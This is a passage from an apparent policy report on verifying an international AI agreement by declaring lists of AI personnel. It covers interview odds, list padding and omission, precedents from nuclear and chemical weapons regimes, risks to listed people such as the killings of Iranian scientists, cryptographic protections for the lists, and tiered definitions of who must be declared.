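Even thousands of interviews could fail to expose a violation. If inspectors interviewed 9,700 people from a list of 70,000, they would almost certainly speak to someone who knew about the violation, but the chance that anyone would reveal it would still be only about 24 per cent. Interviewing everyone on the list would raise that chance to 88 per cent.

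The 20 people and the one-in-ten chance are invented, and the real figures could be much less favourable. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator might involve only a small group of carefully vetted people and keep them under surveillance. With five informed people instead of 20, the chance of meeting one falls to 67 per cent on a list of 500 and to 10 per cent on a list of 5,000. The formula also assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak. Accomplices who have agreed on a story, or whose families have received the same threat, will probably all stay silent. But some may reveal the violation by accident.

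The example is too pessimistic in two other ways. The estimates of 5,000 and 70,000 cover the whole world, while inspectors would often focus on one country. If that country had half of the 5,000 people, 100 interviews there would give a 56 per cent chance of meeting an informed person. Inspectors could also repeat the interviews. Five yearly rounds of 100, each with a fresh random sample from all 5,000, would raise the chance to 87 per cent, although a training run that takes a few months could end long before the last round.

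### Missing names and targeted interviews

The most important assumption by far is that the list includes the people who know about the violation. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could keep a violation from everyone it declares. Inspectors would then have no chance of interviewing someone who knows about it, however many people on the list they interview.

Omitting only some of the informed people is nearly as harmful. Suppose a narrow list of 500 includes only two of the 20 informed people. Inspectors who interview 100 people then have a 36 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the two and a 4 per cent chance of learning about the violation. The odds are almost the same on a list of 5,000 that includes all 20, so leaving out nine-tenths of the informed people does about as much damage as making the list ten times as long.

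If inspectors pick people at random, adding a group to the list improves their chances of meeting someone who knows about a violation only when the group contains a larger share of such people than the list already does. Suppose a list of 500 engineers includes five who know, which gives inspectors a 67 per cent chance of meeting at least one in 100 interviews. Adding 1,000 data centre technicians, 15 of whom know, raises the chance to 75 per cent. If only five of the technicians know, the addition lowers it to 50 per cent. Negotiators would not know these shares in advance, but when deciding whom to add, they could ask which kinds of staff a violation would have to involve.

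Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by targeting their interviews instead of choosing people at random. Suppose an intelligence agency reports unusual activity at one computing cluster, and the list shows that 500 of the 5,000 people on it have worked there. Suppose also that 15 of the 20 people who know about the violation are among those 500. If inspectors chose 100 interviewees from this group instead of the whole list, their chance of meeting an informed person would rise from 33 to 96 per cent. Their chance of learning about the violation would rise from 4 to 26 per cent, even though they had excluded five people who knew.

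A long list can therefore be as easy to use as a short one if it can be sorted by details such as employer, place of work, role and past projects. Baker and colleagues match types of violation to the staff who would probably know about them. For a falsely described training run, these would be the researchers who worked on it; for an undeclared run on a known cluster, they would also include the people who manage the machines.

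Some of these groups are very small. Defeating monitoring devices built into chips would probably require hardware security researchers, and one academic in the field told Baker and colleagues that there are 100 to 200 of them in the United States, including graduate students. Only a few research groups do very good work on attacking hardware, and they know each other. Inspectors could talk to all the leading researchers instead of a random sample.

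A state could respond by padding the list. If it had 500 relevant people and added 4,500 others with similar job titles, it would cut the chance that random interviews would reach an informed person from 99 per cent to 33 per cent, and nobody could accuse it of hiding a name. Baker and colleagues suggest checks that would help against both padding and omission. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, ask whether the number of people is normal for the role, and test whether interviewees know what someone in their job should know. Impostors might also reveal the deception, though the state would presumably choose people it trusted.

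### When the United States paid weapons scientists

A US programme for former Soviet weapons scientists shows how loose eligibility rules can fill a list with the wrong people. The Department of Energy set up the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention in 1994 because it feared that scientists who had lost their pay would sell their skills to terrorists or hostile governments. The programme topped up their salaries while they worked on civilian projects and tried to create private-sector jobs for them. The department said it had supported more than 16,770 people by April 2007.

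In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined 207 of the programme's 929 projects and found or reconstructed payment records for 97 of them. Of the 6,453 people paid on those 97 projects, 3,472, or 54 per cent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. There were also 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, though some of them may be among the 3,472.

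GAO chose the projects by judgement, to cover different places, laboratories and costs, so the 54 per cent figure may not hold for the whole programme. Some of the 3,472 people behind that figure may also have had weapons experience but preferred not to mention it. A separate audit found that 90 per cent of the participants in one American laboratory's project had no such experience. Officials at the laboratory later said the participants had been told not to discuss their weapons work, but payment records showed that the project's leader and other scientists had been free to declare their backgrounds.

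The department's eligibility rule required at least 60 per cent of the people on each project to have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Even on a project that met the rule, up to two participants in five could have had no weapons background. The American laboratories that oversaw the work didn't agree on what the rule was. Representatives of five of them told GAO they aimed for 50 per cent, one aimed for 55, and one didn't know there was a minimum.

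Laboratory officials also disagreed about age. An official at Argonne National Laboratory thought it reasonable to question anyone born in the mid-1960s or later. Senior officials at Livermore wanted to include scientists of any age, whatever their experience, because older colleagues could pass on what they knew. The Livermore view has some merit, since people do learn tacit skills from colleagues. But it would justify including almost anyone at a weapons institute, and a similar argument could put every junior employee of an AI company on a list.

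Checking individuals proved harder than writing the rule. Participants declared their own experience, and then their institute's director and a government ministry certified it. The department described eight to ten stages of review, but its officials usually checked only the main scientists on a project and a few of their colleagues. The Russian government refused to supply résumés, even though Russian institutes were receiving the money. The International Science and Technology Center, which Scher and colleagues cite as the precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, made some of the payments. Its officials told GAO that they could not verify the scientists' backgrounds.

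The lists also went out of date before the work began. One project proposal named 27 people, but 152 received payments, and GAO found no sign that the department had reviewed the others. In another project, the department approved 18 people, but 24 received payments, and only five of those 24 had been on the original list.

Russian and Ukrainian institutes gained money by adding people, and officials at ten of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said the funds helped them recruit or keep younger scientists. Being on an AI list, by contrast, would bring scrutiny, so developers would more often want to leave people off. Inspectors who can't verify that someone has relevant experience also can't verify that someone lacks it, which is another reason to base coverage on records, such as who worked on a declared training run.

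### Weighing extra names against missing ones

Interviewing everyone on a long list takes a lot of staff time, but interrupting their work may be the more serious problem. If two interviewers each spend a day on every interview, the 700 interviews in the table would take about six person-years and the 9,700 nearly 90. Two large governments could provide enough staff for that. They would find it harder to justify interrupting the work of 9,700 people for a 24 per cent chance of learning about a violation. Baker and colleagues similarly consider regular visits to inspectors by all staff impractical for companies such as Amazon's cloud division and the chipmaker TSMC, which each have around 100,000 employees.

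False alarms are a bigger problem when inspectors use the list to track people with know-how. Suppose a hidden project recruits 20 people from the list, and another 1 per cent of those listed disappear that year for innocent reasons, such as illness or a career change. On a list of 500, inspectors would have about 25 disappearances to investigate, 20 of them recruits to the hidden project. On a list of 5,000 they would have about 70, which is still manageable. On a list of 70,000 they would have about 720, and an official who had already closed 100 innocent cases might investigate the next one less carefully.

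Long lists also contain more errors. If 15 per cent of people change jobs each year, a list of 5,000 needs 750 corrections annually and a list of 70,000 needs 10,500. When hundreds of entries are wrong because of ordinary delays in updating, a wrong entry is no longer good evidence of cheating. Governments also end up holding several years of employment history on each person listed unnecessarily.

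How much an omission matters depends on who is left out. Luan says a project needs several of the roughly 150 people who have learned the lessons of earlier training runs, and can then make good use of much less experienced staff. Leaving a few of the 150 off the list could therefore give a hidden project the people it most needs, while leaving off a junior engineer would usually matter little. Even if all 150 attended the big conferences, they would be fewer than one in 450 attendees, so listing every attendee would be a very inefficient way to include them.

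A list also can't be as short as 150 names, because no objective rule would pick out exactly those people. A rule based on past projects and responsibilities will include many others, and it should lean towards including too many as long as the list can still be checked properly. For a country with a large AI industry, a few thousand names is probably about the limit, provided the entries are detailed enough for inspectors to target their interviews. A longer list might still work if it were divided into tiers, with close checks on a small core and light checks on everyone else.

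A list can stay within a limit only if there is a way to take people off it. GAO criticised the Department of Energy for having no criteria for when a scientist or institute should leave its programme. The State Department had a strategy for this in its own similar programme, and the Department of Energy was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had decided no longer needed help. The Department of Energy also kept basing its targets on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 weapons experts after acknowledging that the number had fallen to about 35,000. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving each entry an expiry date, after which the name comes off unless someone gives a reason to renew it.

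## What dangers does being listed bring?

Someone who obtained a copy of the list might want to kill, recruit, control or frighten the people on it. Papers, contributor lists and professional profiles already show where many AI researchers work, but an official declaration would probably be more complete and up to date, and would include engineers who have never published. It would also confirm that a government considers these people important. Removing people from the list when they no longer matter limits how many people it can harm.

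### Killing and abduction

The best-documented cases come from Iran's nuclear programme. In March 2007, Security Council Resolution 1747 added two scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, to a public sanctions list. Iran Watch's *Mohsen Fakhrizadeh* describes them as close colleagues. A 2012 version of the Security Council list records that Iran had refused a request from the IAEA, which checks nuclear declarations, to interview Fakhrizadeh.

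In 2010, attackers killed the nuclear scientists Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, and Abbasi-Davani narrowly survived an assassination attempt. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six killings before 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012. Fakhrizadeh died in 2020 in an ambush with a remote-controlled machine gun outside Tehran.

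Israel killed many more scientists in the 12-Day War of June 2025. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) named 11, including Abbasi-Davani, and the Institute for Science and International Security found eight more deaths in Iranian media reports. Some of the eight may not have been targets. One was a scientist's wife, and another was a prominent AI expert who may have died because of an explosion in a neighbouring building.

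The killings resumed in the 2026 war. The IDF announced the deaths of the current and former heads of SPND, an Iranian defence research organisation that it links to nuclear weapons work. On 12 March, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israeli attacks had killed top nuclear scientists (Arab News, *Netanyahu says Israeli strikes have killed top nuclear scientists*, 2026). He later announced two more deaths (Defense Mirror, *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days*, 2026).

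Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani were both on the UN list, but this does not show that the list led to their deaths. Abbasi-Davani later ran Iran's atomic energy agency, sat in parliament and stood for president, so Israel had little need of the UN list to identify him. In 2018, Israel also stole an archive from Tehran that documented his role in the weapons programme. The list also included Mohammad Eslami, who was alive and running the atomic energy agency when journalists interviewed him in 2025 for Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026). Public lists can also be out of date. The UN restored its list in 2025 after Abbasi-Davani's death, and a notice from Albania's Financial Intelligence Agency shows that he was still on it.

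An Israeli commander told Frontline that planners of the 2025 operation had mapped about 100 scientists and then chosen the most valuable targets. The Washington Post, in an article reposted by Jewish World Review as *Operation Narnia details*, reports that analysts narrowed the 100 to about a dozen and compiled files on their work, movements and homes, "drawing on decades of espionage". A stolen AI declaration that gave each person's role and past projects could save an attacker much of the work of choosing targets. It would help less with finding them at home if it left out addresses.

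Relatives and neighbours are in danger too. The strike on the physicist Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi killed the daughter, son-in-law and grandson of a microbiologist who lived three floors below. According to The Jerusalem Post, a strike on the home of another scientist, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, killed his 17-year-old son while Saber was out. A later strike killed Saber and 15 civilians after he returned to mourn his son.

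There is no good evidence that any government has begun killing people for building AI. Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI scientist who had worked for the defence ministry, died in Nice in March 2026. Israel Hayom (2026) reports that Press TV, an outlet affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, blamed Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. French police called the case unsolved and did not rule out murder. The Revolutionary Guards have, however, threatened to destroy an AI building, an OpenAI data centre in Abu Dhabi, if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Police arrest 20-year-old after Molotov cocktail thrown*.

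Iran also says that its enemies have abducted its scientists. An abductor would look for experts whose skills can't be learned from stolen documents. Interviews abroad could be particularly risky, because a leaked appointment would show where and when to find someone. Inspectors should keep interview schedules separate from the list and share them with as few people as possible.

### Did inspectors leak the names?

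Iran has repeatedly blamed the IAEA for the killings. Gulf News' *Iran says UN agency sending spies, not inspectors* reports that after Shahriari's death, Iran's intelligence minister said there were spies among the inspectors but did not identify any. After the agency published a report on Iran's suspected weapons work in November 2011, Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to the agency's head that releasing the scientists' names had made them targets (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad went further, saying that the agency had given names to "the Zionists", who then killed the scientists, according to Radio Zamaneh.

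The 2011 report came too late to explain the killings of 2010. Iran has also produced little evidence that the IAEA secretly passed names to Israel. When the head of the IAEA asked for proof, Iran sent a book published by its Fars News Agency, according to The Tower. In 2025, Iran presented documents as evidence against Israel and the IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, but The Jerusalem Post found that at least some were public records.

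The agency's documents sometimes leak. According to The Jewish Chronicle, much of the 2011 report reached Western media before its release. This is a good reason to be careful with names, but it does not show that a leak led to a killing.

An AI inspectorate would probably face a similar accusation the first time someone on its list died in suspicious circumstances. It could not disprove the accusation without a complete record of who had seen that person's entry. Even a false accusation would give a government an excuse to stop supplying names.

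### Recruitment and coercion

A foreign intelligence service would usually rather recruit an AI expert than kill one. AI companies already consider themselves targets. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring former American intelligence staff. The head of Strider, a security firm, says that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" that they target countries.

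Spies can already find many possible recruits on professional networking sites, but a list would help them choose, for instance by showing who had recently left a pretraining team for a much less interesting job. Being listed may also make some people easier to recruit. An engineer who can't find work because employers don't want to deal with inspectors has a grievance and may need money. A government planning a hidden project could also use the list to find staff.

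A spy with a stolen list could impersonate an inspector, since people on it would expect to hear from one. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar trick, in which a China-aligned group tried to steal the passwords of people who work on AI policy by posing as an Anthropic employee and a former White House employee. Inspectors could reduce this risk by always making contact through a channel agreed in advance, such as a named official at the developer. Going through the developer would alert it to interviews, so witnesses would also need a private way to check an inspector's identity.

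Anyone who has a person's name and a way to reach them can try to coerce them. During the 12-Day War, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of Iranian scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. It also offered rewards and safety to informants. A list with phone numbers or email addresses would make such a campaign easier, which is a reason to have employers keep the contact details instead.

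### Pressure from the person's own state

A person's own government already has access to the list because it helps to compile it. China restricted AI experts' travel without any such agreement, so a treaty might add little to the government's control there. In a country that has never kept a register, the agreement would give officials the names and a publicly acceptable reason to demand them. A later government could use the register to stop people from leaving or to order them to work on a military project.

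People on the list may also need protection before they meet inspectors, since their government could coach or threaten them. Foreign attempts to recruit informants increase this risk. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Israel wanted Iranian scientists to fear that any colleague might be an informant. Iranian officials could also suspect any scientist of being one, and treat an honest conversation with an inspector as treason.

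Random selection gives some protection, because being chosen for a random interview is not a sign of disloyalty. Inspectors would have to conduct enough of these interviews to hide the few they request because of a tip. They should also avoid blaming individuals for what governments do. Iran refused the interview with Fakhrizadeh, but the UN recorded the refusal beside his name.

### Public harassment and attacks

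Members of the public have already threatened AI company staff. In April 2026, attackers targeted the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twice in three days, first with a Molotov cocktail and then with gunfire. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that authorities said hatred of AI motivated the first attack. The suspect in that attack, who pleaded not guilty, was carrying a document with the names and home addresses of other AI executives and investors, according to IBTimes UK. The criminal complaint, as quoted by The Journal, says only that the details "purported to belong" to such people. Whether or not the details were accurate, whoever wrote the document did not need an official register to compile them.

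Ordinary employees have received threats too. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that San Francisco police responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children.

A leaked list would barely increase the danger to a famous chief executive, but would increase it much more for an engineer whose name appears among hundreds on an old contributor list. The leak would show that the engineer still does frontier work, and campaigners could present the leaked list as an official register of people building dangerous technology.

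Some employees already prefer not to be named. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). A copy of the public list made on 28 July includes 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 are anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison soon afterwards put the total at 1,324.

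Just under a quarter of the signatories in the July copy were therefore anonymous, but their reasons may have had little to do with violence. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former AI company staff wrote that some of them feared retaliation. Six of its 13 signatories stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. But 867 people signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name, and some added that they worked on pretraining. People who sign a public statement may be less worried about being named than colleagues who don't.

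### Ways to protect the list

Harack and colleagues describe a conflict between transparency and security, in which a state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less safe. Listing people creates a similar conflict, because every protection described here makes the list harder to misuse but also makes some kind of cheating harder to detect.

A state could replace each name with a code, so an entry might read "person 0417, pretraining, Lyon, since March 2025". Inspectors could still count people, choose 0417 for an interview and notice when 0417 leaves. But they couldn't compare the entry with publications or ask former colleagues about it, and those checks are much of the reason for having a list. The state could also send someone else to the interview. In small teams, codes may not even conceal who people are. The Swiss report on Apertus credits only 12 people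 with pretraining, so a role and a start date might be enough to identify one of them.

**Names held by the home state.** The home state could keep the names and let inspectors read them in a secure room without taking copies, so there would be no foreign copy to steal. However, the state could change the list between visits. If inspectors asked about one person, they would reveal whom they suspected and might expose an informant. They could hide the name among 20 others, but this would draw official attention to people they had no reason to suspect.

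Keeping names within the country does not prevent leaks either. Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, says that Iran has obtained the names and addresses of 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. Ynetnews' *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* reports that Khatib alleges Israelis supplied the material. The claim may be false, but insiders could plausibly sell such a list.

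The state could encrypt the full list and deposit it with the inspectorate, to be opened only for an approved inspection. If each side held half the key, neither could open the list alone. But while the list stayed sealed, inspectors couldn't use it to notice that a pretraining lead was missing, so it would only help them investigate suspicions they already had. The state could also withhold its half of the key, so the agreement should set a deadline for providing it and treat a refusal as a violation.

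**Cryptographic commitments.** These let a state fix its list on a certain date without revealing any names. For each person, the state calculates:

c = H(m, r)

Here m is the full entry, r is a long random number that the state keeps secret, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the text, or find a different text that gives the same code. The state publishes the resulting code, c. If inspectors later ask to see the entry, the state reveals m and r, and the inspectors repeat the calculation. A different result would show that the state had altered the entry.

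Without the random number, an attacker who could guess the format of the entries could run the details of every known AI researcher through H and look for matches. An ordinary laptop could test 70,000 people in less than a second.

A commitment does not show that an entry is true or that the list is complete. Inspectors have to open some entries to check them, and each entry they open exposes a person. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 entries on a list are false. If inspectors open 100 at random, they have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, and each person on the list has a 1 in 30 chance of exposure. Opening only 30 reduces the chance of exposure to 1 in 100, but it also reduces the chance of finding a false entry to 26 per cent.

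Finding people whom the state left off the list is harder, because inspectors need names from another source. Another cryptographic method could compare those names with the state's entries and reveal only which ones were missing. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run private computations, and the comparison could take place there. The state would have to use the entries it had already committed to, or it could add a missing name just before the test. Inspectors would also need a limit on how many names they could submit. Otherwise, an intelligence service with influence over them could test thousands of researchers' names and reconstruct much of the list.

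**Penalties for leaks.** An agreement could make it a crime to disclose the list, require the inspectorate to compensate people harmed by a leak, and suspend a government's access if its officials were responsible. In his letter, Soltanieh reserved the right to seek damages from the IAEA, which suggests that states would welcome a compensation rule. But a claimant would have to prove where the leak came from. The inspectorate could make this easier by varying a harmless detail in each copy, such as the order of the entries. Penalties might deter a careless official, though probably not a spy. They could also weaken checking if staff became afraid to discuss a suspicious entry with the colleague most likely to understand it.

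### The likeliest targets

The people most useful for inspectors to track are also the most attractive targets. The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia* reports that Israeli officials saw killing Iran's scientists as the most important part of the operation, because their knowledge would take much longer to replace than military commanders or equipment. According to Firstpost, Israeli intelligence sorted the scientists into four tiers, the top one for those who had the most critical knowledge and were hardest to replace. The 11 scientists named by the IDF had an average age of 60, and six had been senior managers at SPND. An AI agreement that ranked people by scarcity and experience would help an attacker choose targets.

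A list should therefore record whether someone meets the rule for inclusion, but not a score or rank. The points system that might help identify experienced engineers would be especially dangerous if inspectors stored the results. Without scores, inspectors would have to decide for themselves whom to interview first, but they could still sort people by broad role. Keeping names and role details in separate systems would also help, since a thief would need to break into both.

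Listing more people gives the top experts some protection. If a list of 3,000 names included the 150 most important people, a thief who picked a name at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of choosing one of them. But this gives little protection to anyone already famous. It also puts the less important people on the list at risk, so protecting the top experts is not a good reason to add them.

The degree of protection should depend on how well known a person already is. Naming a company's chief scientist gives attackers little new information, but it gives inspectors little too. The hardest case is an obscure engineer with a rare skill, whose entry would be especially useful to both. For people like this, the state could hold the names and publish commitments, and inspectors could open a small random sample each year, though they would miss some disappearances that a fully named list would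 reveal.

Risk can also change quickly. A government that gave out names in peacetime might reasonably refuse to update them if another party threatened war. The agreement could let it switch to codes and commitments for a few months, as long as it submitted the commitments before switching. Some governments would exaggerate a threat to hide people from inspectors, so any extension should need the inspectorate's approval. The switch would not protect people whose names other governments had already seen.

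## How would rival definitions classify the same people?

The wording of a definition determines who faces the risks of being listed, and a small change can add or remove a whole group. The easiest way to compare definitions is to apply them to the same people.

### Four sample definitions

These definitions are illustrations, and no draft agreement contains them in this form.

1. Project: anyone who has spent at least 30 working days on a covered project in the past five years, including contractors and suppliers' staff.
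2. Role: anyone whose current job at a company with a covered project is in pretraining, post-training, training data, training infrastructure or architecture research.
3. Leadership: anyone who has had authority to start, stop or change a training run above 10^25 operations (FLOP), or a major part of one.
4. Research: anyone who has worked on restricted research, or who now works in an adjacent area.

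The fourth follows Article IX of the MIRI draft, where restricted research includes better methods of training general-purpose AI.

Suppose that ten people are connected to the same large developer. Two are pretraining leads who have led runs above 10^25 FLOP, one of whom left two years ago and now teaches. A post-training engineer joined three months ago, and a data pipeline engineer has worked on two models in four years. A cluster engineer employed by a cloud company restarts failed jobs on the chips the developer rents, and a technician repairs the machines. The chief executive divides chips between teams but doesn't direct any training. A professor has worked on the developer's unpublished pretraining methods one day a week for two years. A volunteer maintains a free software library that the developer uses, and a payroll clerk works at head office.

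The last two columns are rough judgements, based on the earlier evidence about roles.

| Person | Project | Role | Leadership | Research | Value as know-how holder | Value as witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pretraining lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Pretraining lead who left two years ago | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | High | Low |
| New post-training engineer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Low so far | Moderate |
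| Data pipeline engineer | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Moderate | Moderate |
| Cloud company's cluster engineer | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Moderate to high | High |
| Chief executive | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | Low | High, but often unwilling |
| Data centre technician | Yes | No | No | No | Low | High for hardware |
| Professor with a company post | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Moderate | Moderate |
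| Open-source maintainer | No | No | No | Unclear | Low to moderate | Low |
| Payroll clerk | No | No | No | No | Very low | Usually low |

### Which errors matter

The four definitions agree about only two people, the current pretraining lead and the payroll clerk.

For tracking know-how, the worst error in the table is that the role definition omits the former pretraining lead. Nobody would be monitoring that person if they joined a hidden project. The role definition also omits the cluster engineer, only because a different company pays their salary. The leadership definition includes both leads but omits everyone who might be ready to lead the next run.

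Including too many people does less harm than including too few, but it still burdens some people unnecessarily. Under the project definition, the technician would have to report job changes for five years because of skills that a hidden project could hire almost anywhere. The new post-training engineer is harder to classify. Three months of experience is worth little, but two years might be worth a lot, so whoever maintains the list should reconsider such people regularly.

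The research definition is unclear about four of the ten. Some of these cases would become clearer with time, because Scher and colleagues would let researchers and organisations ask the agreement's Research Controls division what is restricted. But each state would still decide what counts as adjacent.

The important errors are different when the aim is to find witnesses. Omitting the former lead hardly matters, but omitting the technician and the cluster engineer could mean that inspectors never meet anyone who has seen the machines. All four definitions also leave out the payroll clerk, and that might matter too. Baker and colleagues include finance, procurement and legal staff among those who could know about a hidden data centre, and a clerk who paid 40 engineers missing from every declaration would be an excellent witness.

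The project definition does best overall, but it treats the technician and the former lead the same way. An agreement could avoid this by placing people in tiers and giving each tier different duties.

### A tiered definition

For this example, a covered project is one that uses more than 10^24 FLOP in total, including experiments and post-training, or that produces a model close to the best of its time on agreed tests. The sample wording might be:

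1. Each state shall declare by name anyone who (a) has authority to start, stop or change training in a covered project, or a major part of it; (b) has made technical contributions to three covered models; (c) sets research goals for AI agents that can use enough computing power to reach 10^24 FLOP within three months; or (d) can copy a covered project's unreleased weights, alter the logs that inspectors rely on, or allocate its chips.
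2. For each covered project, the state shall declare how many other people have done technical work on the model or its training for at least 30 days in the past year, by role and employer. Employers shall keep these people's names until three years after they leave the project, and shall give them to inspectors within 14 days of a request.
3. During an inspection, inspectors may interview anyone who works at the site, whatever their job and whoever employs them. The operator shall keep a roster of these people.

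The named tier would include both pretraining leads and the chief executive, who qualifies because of control over chips, not know-how. The counted tier would include the new post-training engineer, the data pipeline engineer, the cluster engineer and the professor. The site tier would include the technician, and also the clerk if inspectors visited head office. The maintainer would be in no tier.

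Most cloud engineers can stay in the counted tier until they have worked on three covered models, because inspectors can get their names when needed. If the only choices were to name people or count them, it would be safer to name a cloud engineer with sustained work on a covered project.

### Precedents for the counted and site tiers

The forms that states exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention are one example of how personnel can be counted. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) includes a sample, adapted from a German declaration, that reports 65 people at a military microbiology institute. It divides them by role into 21 scientists, 38 technicians and six administrative and support staff, and by status into 41 military staff and 24 civilians. It also mentions four contractors.

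Iraq is a precedent for giving names on request. Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors, asked Iraq for a list of weapons personnel on 12 December 2002. A joint press statement from the inspectors and the IAEA (2002) reports that Iraq handed over more than 500 names on 28 December. But the list was far from complete. RFE/RL reported that Iraq initially named about 400 experts in biological and chemical weapons, while Blix said reports had linked more than 3,500 people to those programmes.

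Blix could see the gap because inspectors had another source to compare with the list. A count submitted in advance would give them a similar comparison. A state that had declared 300 engineers in January could not easily hand over 40 names in June. It could declare a false count in January, but it would then have to keep its payroll and access records consistent with that count for years.

Chemical weapons inspectors already have something like the site tier. The convention gives them the right to interview "any facility personnel", according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The inspected state can object to a question it considers irrelevant, but if the head of the inspection team insists, the inspectors put the question in writing. A similar procedure would help settle arguments about whether a question was really an attempt to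 learn a company's training methods.

Interviews during chemical weapons inspections take place in front of the state's representatives, which can make it hard for a frightened technician to speak freely. An AI agreement should make private interviews, which the Security Council allowed in Iraq, the normal practice. If staff had to ask for privacy, the request could draw attention to them.

### Joining and leaving the list

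A developer would have 30 days to report that someone had met a condition for the named tier, and the state would pass the entry on. Work done before the agreement would count too.

People would leave the named tier when their look-back period ended. The period might last five years after they last worked in pretraining or training infrastructure, three years for post-training, and one year for people listed only because of what they controlled. If the agreement had halted development, inspectors could renew the listing of anyone whose know-how was still current.

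No entry should expire while a person's whereabouts are unknown. Otherwise, a pretraining lead could disappear into a hidden project and drop off the list a few years later.

Records for the counted tier should cover a shorter period. Employers would keep the names of people who had left in the past three years, and inspectors could ask for an old roster if they suspected that a group had moved together. This is weaker than yearly tracking, but far fewer people would have to report every new job.

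### Contesting a listing

Developers will make mistakes, and some people will have good reason to object. For example, a data engineer might be on the named list for contributing to three covered models, when one of the credits was for helping with a blog post announcing one of the models. The engineer should be able to see the entry and the reason for it, then have 30 days to object in writing. A small panel could check the project's records and move the engineer to the counted tier.

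The panel should include people from outside the engineer's country and be able to speak to the engineer alone, since a government might pressure someone valuable into objecting. The developer would have to prove that the engineer met the condition. The panel would then have 60 days to decide, using facts such as dates and permissions. It shouldn't collect a new assessment of the engineer's talent, because that would be useful to a spy.

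The Chemical Weapons Convention has a comparable procedure for rejecting inspectors. A state has 30 days to refuse a proposed inspector and doesn't have to give a reason. The same right would be too generous for a list of AI personnel, because a state could use it to remove its best people. The convention also prevents a state from having someone removed from an inspection team after it has received notice of the inspection. An AI agreement should have a similar rule, so that an objection made after inspectors have asked to see someone doesn't delay the interview.

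Other states also need a way to challenge omissions. They could submit a name with evidence, such as a contributor list or a former colleague's statement, and the person's home state would have to explain why the person was not in the named tier. The MIRI draft's system of rulings would also help. If the panel published its reasoning without names, developers could settle similar cases themselves.

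### A small team with a cheaper method

Suppose 12 people find a training method that needs only 10^23 FLOP to produce a model near the frontier. They could train the model on 128 chips in a little over three weeks. The first part of the covered-project test would not cover them because they use too little computation. The second part would, but only after they had trained the model and someone had tested it.

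If the team is working in secret, inspectors probably won't find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider satellites reliable for detecting data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but warn that satellites might not detect smaller ones. They also note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. The early research is even harder to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

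This makes it more useful to know where experienced people are, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, both from MIRI, include monitoring of researchers' employment. If three of the 12 had once led training at a large developer, they would be in the named tier and would have to falsify their yearly updates. An inspector who asked to meet them might discover the deception.

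If all 12 were newcomers, none would be on the list, and the tiered definition would fail. Lowering the threshold enough to include every such team would also bring in many ordinary researchers. Inspectors could still ask about a particular person, but they would sometimes have no reason to.

### A state that retitles jobs

If a government moved 40 pretraining engineers to a weather institute and called them "scientific software officers", a role definition based on titles would immediately stop covering them. The tiered definition would still cover those who had led training or worked on three models, because their past work puts them in the named tier. The others would appear on the developer's old roster for three years.

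A developer could evade the definition more subtly by leaving titles alone and dividing authority among many people. If a committee of 30 approved every change to a training run, the developer could argue that no individual had authority over the run. The definition should therefore treat every voting member as having authority. The developer would then have to name all 30 or give the power to fewer people.

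As another check, Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that their organisation is doing no restricted research. An agreement could require a similar statement that the staff declaration is complete. This would take little effort and would force a dishonest employer to involve more people in the lie. But a government that can rename 40 jobs can probably also find five people to sign a false statement, and Scher expects this kind of statement to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

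### A company with staff in several countries

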